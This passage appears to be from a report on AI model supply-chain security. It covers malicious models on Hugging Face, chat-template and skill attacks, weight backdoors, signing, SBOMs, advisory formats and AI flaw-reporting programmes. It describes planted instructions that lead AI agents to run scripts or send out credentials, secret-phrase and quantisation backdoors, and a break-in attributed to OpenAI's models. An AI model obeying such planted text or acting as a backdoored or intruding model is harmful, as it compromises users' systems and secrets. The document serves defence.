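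The 41 malicious models came from 105,000 that users had uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Picklescan detected 23 of them when Ali and Case ran it themselves, many more than the hub had flagged. They don't explain the difference, but the hub may have used another version or not finished its scans. The true number of malicious models was probably higher than 41, since ModelShield had found only five of the eight confirmed in the smaller sample. If it missed the same share of the larger set, the total would be about 66, though eight models are too few for a reliable estimate.

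Ali and Case also scanned 30,000 models on ModelScope, a Chinese hub, and 10,000 on Kaggle, which Google owns. They found no malicious ones on either. At Hugging Face's rate, they would have expected about 16:

*Expected* = 41 ÷ 105,000 × 40,000 ≈ 16

That difference may only reflect where security researchers upload their tests. Ali and Case considered just two of the 41 to be real-world malware. At that rate, they would have expected fewer than one case on the other two hubs combined, so finding none is weak evidence that those hubs are safer.

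Two other searches give very different rates. Ali and Case write that an earlier project, MalHug, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 on Hugging Face. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) that a November 2026 scan of 3.27 million public repositories found five. That scan looked for malware and hidden instructions in GGUF, a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers. Because the rates depend so much on what each search counted, they can't show whether the hub is getting safer.

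### How long harmful files stay up

Some harmful files have passed the scanners. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two models that gave an attacker control of the user's computer and apparently went unnoticed for more than eight months. Hugging Face then removed them and improved Picklescan.

One of the two real-world cases that Ali and Case found in spring 2026 was resolved faster. It posed as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. According to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, it had been up for three days, and each of the hub's scanners either reported "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the report.

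| Harmful content | Time online | Downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two models, found in early 2025 | Apparently over 8 months | Unknown |
| False Qwen2 model, March 2026 | 3 days until found, up to 2 more until removal | 108 when found |
| False OpenAI model, May 2026 | Under 18 hours when found | About 244,000, probably inflated |
| Five GGUF models, November 2026 | Up to 15 days | 2,807 |

The fake OpenAI model copied the description of Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI model that removes personal information from text. Its instructions told users to run a script that installed password-stealing software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the fake model reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Researchers suspect that the attackers inflated the download count to make the model look trustworthy, in which case the real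 number of downloads is unknown. Six more repositories used a similar script.

The GGUF case shows why a single scan at upload isn't enough. The first of the five models appeared on 14 November, according to HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*. That model and a second one contained a hidden Windows program, but nothing that would start it. On 26 November, the attacker changed their chat templates, the text that formats a conversation before the model reads it. The two models then began each answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran it would launch the program. The other three models contained hidden instructions for AI agents to download and run a script themselves.

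*免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, by 黃 for the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports 2,428 downloads by 27 November and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed all five on 29 November, an increase of 379 in about two days. The article says the early versions were completely clean, but HeadTopics reports that the malware was there from the start. If HeadTopics is right, someone who downloaded a model on 20 November still has the malware on disk, although nothing in that version would start it.

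Malspark, the research organisation that found the five models, released a free tool called GGUF Radar. It can check a model's template and look for hidden programs without downloading the whole file. It can also make a clean copy with the same weights. The safetensors format would have kept out the hidden program but not the instructions, because models in that format also use chat templates.

Some attackers can keep operating after a hub removes their files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a repository that had served malware to Android phones for about 29 days, with a new variant roughly every 15 minutes. Hugging Face removed the malware quickly after the security company Bitdefender reported it, but the operation moved to another link.

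In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 Spaces, small web applications that Hugging Face hosts, that steered people towards malware on other websites. Hugging Face disabled them, but according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the researchers think the attackers expect each batch to last only a couple of days and prepare the next one in the meantime.

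### Reports, removals and the people who already have the file

Researchers can email Hugging Face's security address to report a harmful model. Users can also flag a repository, and the report can appear as a public discussion on its page. In one such thread, *Illegal or restricted content*, Lionhearrtt's complaint was the single word "Suspicious". A reply explained that the file was a harmless 44-byte demonstration of a bug, and a later comment reads "My mistake". Public discussion is a good way to correct such errors, but it also alerts real attackers that someone has noticed them. PyPI avoids this by keeping reports private.

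Hugging Face's scanning pages don't mention publishing an advisory when a model is removed or notifying people who have downloaded it. *Malware Scanning* says that if the owner of a flagged repository deletes the suspicious file, the repository "will appear back as safe". This is useful to new visitors, who need to know that the current files are safe, but someone who already downloaded the bad file and returns to check will find no warning. If the whole repository has been removed, there is no page to check.

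The people who found the malicious files have filled part of this gap. In *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the security company HiddenLayer told anyone who ran the fake OpenAI model to treat the computer as fully compromised, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. HiddenLayer also told them to wipe the computer before logging in to anything from it, and to replace every password and token stored on it. Ali published advisories on a personal website with the fake Qwen2 model's address, its file size and the server it contacted.

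These warnings are good for anyone who reads them, but a scanner can't collect them the way it collects OSV records. GitHub imports malware reports for eight package registries but no model hubs. To check its downloaded models, a company would have to follow security firms' blogs and copy the repository names by hand.

Hugging Face could itself keep a public, machine-readable page for each malicious repository it removes, listing the name, the dates and the harmful files. Emailing past downloaders would be harder, because people can download most public models without an account. The hub has emailed users in other emergencies. In 2024, when it suspected that intruders had accessed some of the secrets stored in Spaces, it revoked the affected tokens and emailed the members concerned (Dataconomy, 2024).

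### What Hugging Face told users in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 raised a larger worry, that someone might have altered genuine models on the hub. The break-in began when Hugging Face's systems processed a malicious dataset, and two flaws in that process let the dataset run code on one of the company's machines. The intruders then collected credentials and reached several internal systems. Hugging Face didn't know at first who was responsible. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruders were OpenAI's models.

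Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, told users three things about integrity and access:

- The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces.
- It had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.
- The intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company was still checking whether this included partner or customer data, and would contact anyone affected directly.

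The first statement is weaker than the second. Verifying a package means checking it and finding it intact, while the strength of a "no evidence" statement depends on how much the company had examined and how good its logs were. The cautious wording was reasonable, since a complete check of millions of repositories within days would have been difficult, but the statement didn't give users a way to check their own copies.

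Hugging Face recommended that everyone replace their access tokens and review recent account activity. It published a long technical report later in July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post, cautions that even if no unauthorised package shipped, the intruder may still have had the access to change a package.

In a comment on the July notice, one reader asked whether there was a notification feed for future security incidents. Even a user who depends on the hub every day could easily have missed a blog post.

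### Behaviour trained into the weights

All the scanners described so far look for code, known malware or suspicious activity on the computer. A backdoor in a model's weights, such as a secret phrase that makes the model write insecure programs, involves none of these. Picklescan finds no function name to list, and ModelShield wouldn't detect the backdoor because the model makes the same requests to the operating system whether or not the code it writes is secure.

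A tester could try to find the secret phrase by experiment, but the number of possibilities is enormous. Suppose that the phrase is three tokens long and the model knows 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that it reads:

*Possible phrases* = 100,000³ = 10¹⁵

At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take more than 30,000 years. The tester would also have to recognise the harmful answer, and a subtle security hole can look like an ordinary mistake. Practical detection methods therefore have to narrow the search, for instance by looking for traces of the trigger inside the model. If a search finds nothing, the model may still have a backdoor that the method can't detect.

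Comparing a model's checksum with that of the genuine original will reveal tampering, but not what changed. It can't reveal a backdoor that the publisher built in from the start, because there is no clean original to compare.

Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer digits to save memory, complicates testing further. People who run models at home commonly use quantised copies. *Mind the Gap*, by Egashira, Staab and colleagues, demonstrates an attack in which the full-precision model seems harmless but its quantised copy misbehaves. Earlier attacks worked only on simpler rounding methods, but this one works on the GGUF family, which the popular programs Ollama and llama.cpp use.

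Rounding can make this possible because it turns small differences between weights into larger ones. With one decimal place, for example, 0.44 becomes 0.4 and 0.46 becomes 0.5. Egashira and colleagues exploit the difference between the original and the rounded weights.

A safety test of the original model therefore doesn't show that the quantised copies are safe, and testers would have to examine each copy separately. The publisher of a bad copy may also be innocent, having only converted a model that looked fine. An advisory about such a model would need to warn against both using the existing copies and making new ones.

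### Agent skills and tool servers

Plain text can also be dangerous to an AI agent, as the GGUF templates showed. A skill is a set of instructions an agent follows to do a particular task. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on a campaign that the security company Zenity Labs had found on skills.sh, a public registry run by the cloud company Vercel.

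The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless until they had many installs. Then they added instructions that told agents to collect and send away passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. Zenity also found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty names that it thinks attackers had reserved for later.

One family of skills had more than 1.7 million installs. One person can install a skill several times, and some installs may date from before the attack, because the skills began as harmless copies. The number of people who lost credentials is unknown and could be far smaller.

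Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but anyone who had already installed one has to delete it by hand. Affected users had to hear about the problem from Zenity or the press. OpenSourceMalware is one of the few collections that cover skills, and its count of malicious OpenClaw skills had passed 700 by March. It can help only people who check it and know which skills their agents have.

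Tool servers are programs that let an agent use things such as databases and web browsers. Many use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The LiteLLM malware reached FutureSearch's developer in March through a tool server. That server came from PyPI, so PyPI's quarantine and the OSV records applied to it as they would to any other package.

A tool server that a code editor fetched automatically is harder to match to a warning, because a scanner that reads only a project's lock file would miss it. If a tool server runs on another company's computers, the user has no file to scan and depends on that company to report a problem.

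## Naming a model so that a warning can find its copies

A package warning works because a name and version number, such as `litellm` 1.82.8, identify the same release for everyone who installs it from PyPI. Models have no equally reliable label. A publisher can change a model's files without changing its name, and other people convert or retrain the model and upload the results under new names. A warning about the original may never reach the people who run these copies.

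### When the files change but the name doesn't

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner and name, such as `microsoft/deberta-v3-base`. The name points to a Git repository, where the publisher can replace the weights at any time. The usual loading command, `from_pretrained("Author/ModelName")`, fetches the latest version. In the GGUF attack of November 2026, the attacker changed the chat templates of two models that people were already downloading. If a warning gives only the models' names, users can't tell from it whether they downloaded the old templates or the new ones.

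Git gives each saved state of a repository, called a commit, a 40-character hash that depends on its contents and history. This hash is the closest thing most models have to a version number. A user who adds it to the loading command gets the same files every time.

Commit hashes are harder to use in an advisory than version numbers, though. "Below 0.22.0" covers every older release of vLLM, but commit hashes have no order, so a tool has to check the repository's history to learn which of two commits came first. If the hub has deleted the repository, that history may be gone. Even correcting a typo in the description creates a new commit, so one bad weights file can belong to dozens of commits. A model advisory should therefore list every harmful commit, along with a hash of the harmful file, which stays the same across all of them.

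### Abandoned account names

A stranger can also take over an owner's name, as Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated for the security company Palo Alto Networks in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). When an organisation deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name and upload a new model under the old model's name. Programs that request the old model then receive the new one.

If the owner deleted the account, those programs would have failed for a while, which might have alerted somebody. It's worse if the owner transferred the models first, for example after a takeover by another company. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the programs keep working and nobody has a reason to edit them. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the programs fetch the attacker's model, with no interruption for users to notice.

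Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Vertex AI, a Google service that can run Hugging Face models. Google still listed some models as verified although their owners' accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered one of these account names and uploaded a model that opened a remote connection to their server. When they deployed it on Vertex AI, they gained access to the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and they found thousands of open-source projects that used names anyone could claim. Google now checks daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist, but the researchers considered the general problem unsolved when they published in September 2025.

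A reused name also makes advisories ambiguous, because it refers to two different models. An advisory that gives only the name would flag people who have had the genuine model for years as well as the attacker's victims. npm avoids this for malicious packages by keeping a placeholder under the name.

Pinning to a commit protects users here because the attacker's repository won't contain the genuine commit unless the attacker uploads the genuine files. If the commit is missing, the download fails and the user doesn't get the malicious model.

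### Package URLs

A package URL, or purl, puts a component's type, owner, name and version into one line that software can read. It became an international standard in December 2025 with Ecma International's *ECMA-427* (2025). Here is one for a package and one for a model:

```
pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8
pkg:huggingface/microsoft/deberta-v3-base@559062ad13d311b87b2c455e67dcd5f1c8f65111
```

Package-URL's *PURL TYPES* sets the rules for each type. For Hugging Face, the version is the commit hash in lower case. The owner and model names are case-sensitive, unlike PyPI names, so a tool that converts everything to lower case would fail to match some models.

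The general purl syntax makes the version optional, and a purl without one is as vague as the model's name. The Hugging Face type also has no field for the file format, although one repository often holds the same model in several formats. If only the pickle file is malicious, a warning that relies on the purl will also flag people who loaded the safetensors file. The syntax allows a file path at the end, such as `#pytorch_model.bin`, which would solve this if publishers and scanners agreed to use it.

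When a company copies a public model into its own systems, the copy's purl can also fail to show which model it came from. Many companies keep their models in MLflow, whose purls look like `pkg:mlflow/creditfraud@3` followed by the address of the company's server. The type for container registries, `oci`, is better for tracing copies because its version is a hash of the contents, which is the same for identical copies wherever they are stored.

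According to Package-URL, version 5.2.0 of the CVE record format accepts purls. If a CNA decided that a compromised model deserved a CVE ID, it could use a purl to identify the model precisely without waiting for NIST to add a product name.

### One compromised model and four copies

Suppose that someone finds a backdoor in the weights of an invented model, `larkspur/lark-7b`, and Hugging Face removes it. By then, other people have published four models made from it:

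- an exact copy of the files under another account
- a GGUF version, converted and quantised to run on a laptop
- a fine-tune, which a medical software company trained further on its own data
- a merge with another model of the same structure, `heron-7b`.

The simplest way to merge two models is to average them:

*Merged weight* = (weight in lark-7b + weight in heron-7b) ÷ 2

If a weight is 0.44 in one model and 0.10 in the other, merging the models by averaging makes it 0.27. More elaborate methods have rules for which changes to keep when the models conflict.

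The table shows which copies a warning would reach, depending on what the scanner compares.

| Copy | Repository name | Hash of the weights file | Recorded ancestry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copy | No | Yes | If the uploader named lark-7b |
| GGUF version | No | No | If the converter named lark-7b |
| Fine-tune | No | No | If the company named lark-7b |
| Merge | No | No | If the publisher named lark-7b as a parent |

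A warning that identifies the model only as `larkspur/lark-7b` will miss people whose records no longer use that name. Including the hash lets people identify exact copies that have been renamed, but changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. An advisory could add the hashes of known GGUF versions, but people can keep making new ones with different settings.

Hashes work better if the problem is in a file that people tend to copy unchanged, such as the tokenizer or a chat template. A fine-tune may have new weights but still contain the original harmful template.

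Adapters are easier to trace than fine-tunes. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) describes an adapter as a small trained module added to a base model without changing the base. Users also need a copy of the base, which a scanner can find by its name or hash.

Recorded ancestry is the only method that can find all four copies, but it can't show whether they are harmful. Further training may have weakened the backdoor, and averaging may have removed it or left it working, so someone has to test each model. Until then, whoever sends the alert should ask users to check the model and shouldn't call it compromised.

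### How much ancestry people record

On Hugging Face, publishers can record a model's parent in a tag such as `base_model:finetune:larkspur/lark-7b`. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, describes how these tags link a fine-tune to its parent's owner and name. The tag has no commit hash, which is a serious gap if an attacker tampered with a genuine model for a short time. If lark-7b was compromised only from 3 to 5 June, the tag on a fine-tune published on 10 June wouldn't show whether its publisher had started from the compromised version.

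Ancestry can also break partway down a family tree. If 80% of publishers name the parent, and each decides independently, the chance of tracing a model back through three generations is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%

The 80% is invented, and the real figure is hard to establish because a model with no parent tag may have an undisclosed parent or may have been trained from scratch. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* built its family tree from several kinds of metadata because no single field was complete. Stalnaker (2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* and observed that people know little about how models are related, despite the consequences for security.

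Even simpler information is often missing. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) collected 1,048,575 model entries and kept 515,480 of them (49.2%) to sort by task. The rest presumably had no usable task tag. (The number collected is the most an Excel sheet can hold below a header row, so a spreadsheet may have cut the list short.) A model's task is easier to record than its ancestry, so I'd be surprised if the ancestry data were more complete.

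Some researchers try to work out ancestry from the models themselves. *Witness Overlap* (2026) cites several such methods, including TensorGuard, which compares models' gradients, and LLM DNA, which compares how they behave. These methods could find relatives that publishers didn't declare, but a strong resemblance alone doesn't show which model came first. The order matters for a warning because a backdoor that first appeared in lark-7b puts its children at risk but not its parent.

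### What a signature proves

A digital signature can show that a model's files are the ones its publisher released. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced a free tool for this in April 2025, developed through OpenSSF by people from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. It works with any model format, in four steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model.
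2. It writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result as `model.sig`.
4. The user's software computes the hashes again, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the manifest. A publisher can sign with a private key, a certificate or Sigstore, a service that ties the signature to an online identity. With Sigstore, the user has to specify the expected signer and the login provider that confirmed the signer's identity, as the commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* show.

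An attacker who takes over an abandoned account name can still sign a malicious model, but under a different identity. A signature check will reject the model only if it requires the original owner's signature rather than any valid one.

Like any signed file, a model with the right signature can come from a hostile publisher. The signature also stays valid after someone discovers a backdoor, so users still need a warning.

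A signature also doesn't show how someone trained the model or which model they started from. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a post on the signing project's GitHub page, ralphbean lists a build record and a bill of materials as separate statements that a publisher can sign. Converting a signed model creates new files that don't match the manifest. The person who converted it can sign the new files, but they are then vouching only for the conversion.

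HiddenLayer reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue, NGC, and Google's Kaggle are adopting the signatures. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) still labelled the software "alpha", an early stage of development. Nobody seems to have published a count of signed models on Hugging Face.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software in a form that a scanner can read. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe models. *Minimum Elements*, a GitHub discussion about a tool that checks SBOMs, sets out where CycloneDX keeps the main facts. A model has the component type `machine-learning-model`, a "model card" section describes its training, and datasets are separate components of type `data`. CycloneDX also has a `pedigree` field for ancestors. The invented fine-tune could be listed like this, with shortened hashes:

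```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "lark-notes",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/medco/lark-notes@9c41...",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e07b..."}],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "lark-7b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/larkspur/lark-7b@51fa..."
    }]
  }
}
```

This entry gives the parent's exact commit, which Hugging Face's tag does not. A hospital that received the entry from its supplier could match a warning about lark-7b even if it had never heard of that model.

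SPDX has had sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0. It records ancestry as a relationship between two entries, such as `descendantOf`, and uses `trainedOn` for datasets. BSI's *TR-03183* (2025), Germany's SBOM guideline, raised its minimum SPDX version from 2.2.1 to 3.0.1, which includes these features.

### What governments recommend

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the general idea of an SBOM for AI. In May 2026, the group published a list of minimum contents in seven categories: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). Under this list, each model should have at least one identifier, such as a purl, and a hash of its weights or other files.

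The G7 list is less helpful on lineage, which it puts in the model's description alongside abilities and limitations. A person can read this, but the lineage would be hard for a scanner to extract if every publisher worded it differently. The list also has a field for relationships between components, which can record that one is "largely derived from" another. That field would be a much better place to name a parent model, if publishers use it.

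CISA wrote *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (July 2026) with 17 partner agencies. The guidance covers software in general and defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. By this definition, the base model is a dependency of an adapter but not of a fine-tune, which runs without it. SBOM authors may also leave out files that aren't code, which could include a safetensors file because it holds only numbers. Yet a recipient is supposed to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't listed. For a fine-tune of lark-7b, that conclusion could easily be wrong. CISA accepts that AI may need additional fields and refers readers to the G7 list.

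Neither document is binding. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following the G7 list could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

Producing a full SBOM for an AI model is a lot of work, but a warning needs only a small part of the information. The G7 list includes the origin of the training data, its statistical properties and the tools that processed it, and CISA wants a new SBOM for every version. This is a lot to ask of a hobbyist who uploads a dozen quantised copies in an evening. CISA also worries that frequent updates to cloud services could overwhelm both the companies that produce SBOMs and those that receive them. For warnings, conversion software could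 automatically record the parent model, which it has already read, and compute the hashes.

Accuracy is a harder problem, because the people who write an SBOM are often describing their own product, and an attacker can leave out the parent model or falsely name a reputable one. CISA expects authors to correct mistakes promptly, but its guidance doesn't cover how to check that an SBOM is accurate or complete. CISA also asks authors to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld. This would help with models, because a recipient who sees "parent unknown" would know that a scan with no matches proves little.

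The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group concedes that an SBOM isn't enough without advisories and scanners that check it against them. Packages have both, but models have almost no advisories that a scanner could use.

### What a model advisory would contain

The OSV format doesn't appear to include any model hub among its ecosystems. OpenSSF's *OSV Schema* listed 24 sources of vulnerability data in July 2025, including PyPI, npm and the Linux kernel, but no model hubs. GitHub's malware advisories don't cover model hubs either.

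If OSV added Hugging Face, a record for the invented backdoor might look like this, again with shortened hashes:

```
{
  "id": "EXAMPLE-2026-1",
  "published": "2026-06-12T09:00:00Z",
  "summary": "Backdoor in the weights of lark-7b",
  "affected": [{
    "package": {
      "ecosystem": "Hugging Face",
      "name": "larkspur/lark-7b"
    },
    "versions": ["51fa...", "c20e..."]
  }],
  "database_specific": {
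    "files": [
      {"path": "model.safetensors", "sha256": "8d3b..."}
    ],
    "derived_models": [
      {"name": "hobbyist/lark-7b-GGUF", "status": "backdoor confirmed"},
      {"name": "medco/lark-notes", "status": "not tested"}
    ]
  }
}
```

The two commits under `versions` limit the warning to the harmful files, even if someone later reuses the account name. The file hash identifies exact copies elsewhere, and the list of derived models covers converted and retrained versions. The `status` field separates untested models from confirmed cases. However, existing scanners would probably ignore the file hashes and derived models, because `database_specific` has no common rules. OSV would have to make them standard fields before scanners could rely on them.

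OSV can already describe a range of Git commits without naming an ecosystem, so someone could publish a basic record for a Hugging Face model today. But once the hub deletes the repository, a tool can't work out which commits the range includes. The scanner would also need to know which commit each local model came from, and a weights file copied to another folder doesn't normally carry that information.

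Hugging Face is best placed to write these records. It has the commit history and parent tags of every public model, and it could save the relevant ones before it removes a harmful repository. An outside researcher who arrives after the removal may have only a name and one downloaded copy.

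## Reporting programmes for flaws and incidents in AI systems

Several organisations collect reports of flaws and incidents in AI systems, including many that would not fit in a vulnerability database. For example, when a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, there may be no faulty code to fix and no version number to list. Most of these collections help people learn from past failures, but they are much less useful to a team that has just installed a compromised package.

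### What each programme collects

MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods used to attack AI systems. EC-Council, a security training organisation, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it. MITRE also collects incident reports confidentially through ATLAS's AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers their organisation for membership of a trusted community that receives the anonymised reports (MITRE, 2024). Colter, Bendelac and colleagues based the incident records on STIX, a standard format that security programs use to exchange information about threats (*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024).

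The offer of membership gives companies a reason to report, and anonymity protects those that would rather not admit to a break-in. However, everyone outside the community, probably including most small companies, does not receive the warning.

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, an American non-profit, runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which started with 13 vulnerabilities and five reports. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 more reports in 2026, when the project narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, such as chatbots, the models behind them and the tools for building them.

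The first 58 reports for 2026 in AVID's *Database* cover flaws that already had CVE IDs, mostly in AI tools such as PyTorch and MLflow. The next 66 describe prompt injections and jailbreaks, which get a model to break its safety rules. At least 50 of the others come from running one testing program, garak, on a single model, Kimi-K2, with a separate report for each test. The total number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how many different problems AVID has recorded.

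The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects incidents reported in the news. It had 1,140 by mid-2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a largely automated monitor that was then adding about 330 reports a month.

Some bug bounty programmes specialise in AI. The finder of the vLLM settings flaw reported it through huntr, a bounty site for machine-learning software. Mozilla's 0DIN covers flaws in AI systems themselves and coordinates between the finder and the affected companies.

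| Programme | Who may submit | Who checks | What a record contains | Public? | Records | Can software act on it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS case studies | Anyone can propose one | MITRE | How an attack worked and which techniques it used | Yes | 57 | Tools can read it, but it describes methods of attack |
| AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | MITRE, which removes identifying details | The affected system, the attack and how someone detected it | Members only | Unknown | Yes, if a member's tools read STIX |
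| AVID | Anyone | AVID's team, for reports sent by form | One failure with evidence, sometimes with a CVE ID | Yes | 277 from one 2026 release, plus older ones | Tools can import it, but not as a standard package feed |
| AIID | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | AIID, which adds some details itself | A harmful event, with news reports about it | Yes | 1,140 by mid-2025 | Not for matching packages |
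| OECD monitor | No public form; software collects news | Mostly automated | An AI-written summary with labels for the type of harm | Yes | About 330 added a month in 2025 | Not for matching packages |
| huntr and 0DIN | Security researchers | The bounty programme and the affected developer | A flaw and how to reproduce it | Often, after a private phase | No combined total | Only through an advisory or CVE record that follows |

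*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms take very different amounts of work to complete. MITRE's incident form has 53 fields, 15 of them compulsory, while OpenAI's bug bounty form has seven. A long form gives the recipient more to act on but discourages people from reporting. Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and many AI researchers didn't know that some of the channels existed.

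### Learning from an attack and reacting to one

The OECD monitor's entry on the March attack on LiteLLM, *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems*, names the two malicious versions and the group behind them. It labels the affected groups as workers and businesses, and the types of harm as "Economic/Property" and "Human or fundamental rights". An AI system wrote both the entry's summary and the explanation of why the attack counts as an incident.

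The summary has no instruction to remove the package or replace stolen credentials. It also omits the times of the attack, which a company would need to search its build logs. The version numbers are in the middle of a sentence, where a person can read them, but OSV's record of the same attack has them in a field that a scanner can compare with a list of installed packages.

The entry is reasonable as a record for learning from incidents. A ministry that wants to know how often attackers target AI developers needs consistent labels across thousands of incidents, and it can wait a week for them. LiteLLM's users needed a warning sooner, because an attacker may start using stolen credentials within hours, as happened after the second attack on LiteLLM, in October.

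Neither AVID nor ATLAS publishes at anything like that speed. AVID plans a release every one to two weeks. ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, according to Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. If an attack is equally likely on any day, the average wait for the next release is half the interval:

*AVID* = 7 to 14 days ÷ 2 = 3.5 to 7 days

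*ATLAS* = 30 days ÷ 2 = 15 days

These figures are optimistic because they apply only if someone has the record ready by the next release. AVID's 2026 list includes 30 flaws dated 20 March 2025, so they were at least nine months old when they got their AVID numbers. MITRE has started writing "Rapid Response Reports" on major incidents, which should shorten the wait for information about some attacks.

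A member of AI Incident Sharing might hear of an attack sooner, but only if another victim filled in MITRE's form while the attack was still under way. Callum McMahon, who discovered the March attack on LiteLLM, emailed PyPI and the maintainers and then published a blog post. Someone in that position seems to have little reason to fill in the form first.

Bug bounties wouldn't have helped either, because they normally begin with a private phase. That phase lasted 75 days for the vLLM flaw, which would be far too long for a compromised release.

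Late records are more useful for models, because a downloaded model can stay on a company's disks for months. An entry that appears two weeks after someone discovers a backdoor could reach people who still use the model. AVID's scope includes downloadable models, but users could check their copies only if the entry listed the harmful files' hashes.

Old records can also help a team improve its defences. AVID lists four flaws in Picklescan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses on pickle files. One lets an attacker build a file that crashes Picklescan but still loads in PyTorch. A company that relies on Picklescan should know this, even if it learns of it a year later. Colter and colleagues describe how HiddenLayer's researchers hid ransomware inside ResNet18, an image-recognition model. A security team can use the example to test its own scanners, though it doesn't identify any harmful model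 the team may already have.

### One flaw in many companies' systems

A single project can usually fix an ordinary vulnerability, but a jailbreak that works on one company's chatbot may also work on its competitors'. AVID labels most of its 2026 jailbreaks "Multiple Model". Longpre and colleagues call flaws that affect many systems "universal".

The person who finds a universal flaw has to tell each company separately. To reach Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's bug bounty and CERT/CC, they would have to fill in at least 30 compulsory fields:

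5 + 8 + 4 + 13 = 30

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Many people understandably tell only one company or post jailbreaks on social media. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw.

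The proposed remedy is coordinated flaw disclosure, which would extend the software industry's practice of coordinated disclosure to AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces the effort to a 2024 workshop, where participants called for standard flaw reports, AI disclosure programmes and better infrastructure for sharing reports. Longpre and other researchers argued for coordinated flaw disclosure in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. The paper defines flaws broadly, to include safety problems and other harmful effects as well as security problems, and their later work does the same. Some of them have also argued for legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

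FLARE-AI puts much of this into practice with a single reporting form:

1. The reporter answers three yes-or-no questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intentions use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the last answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.
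2. The form shows only the questions that fit the case. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The system turns the answers into a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download without leaving a copy on the server.
4. It suggests recipients, such as the affected developers, CERT/CC and incident databases, and the reporter chooses among them.

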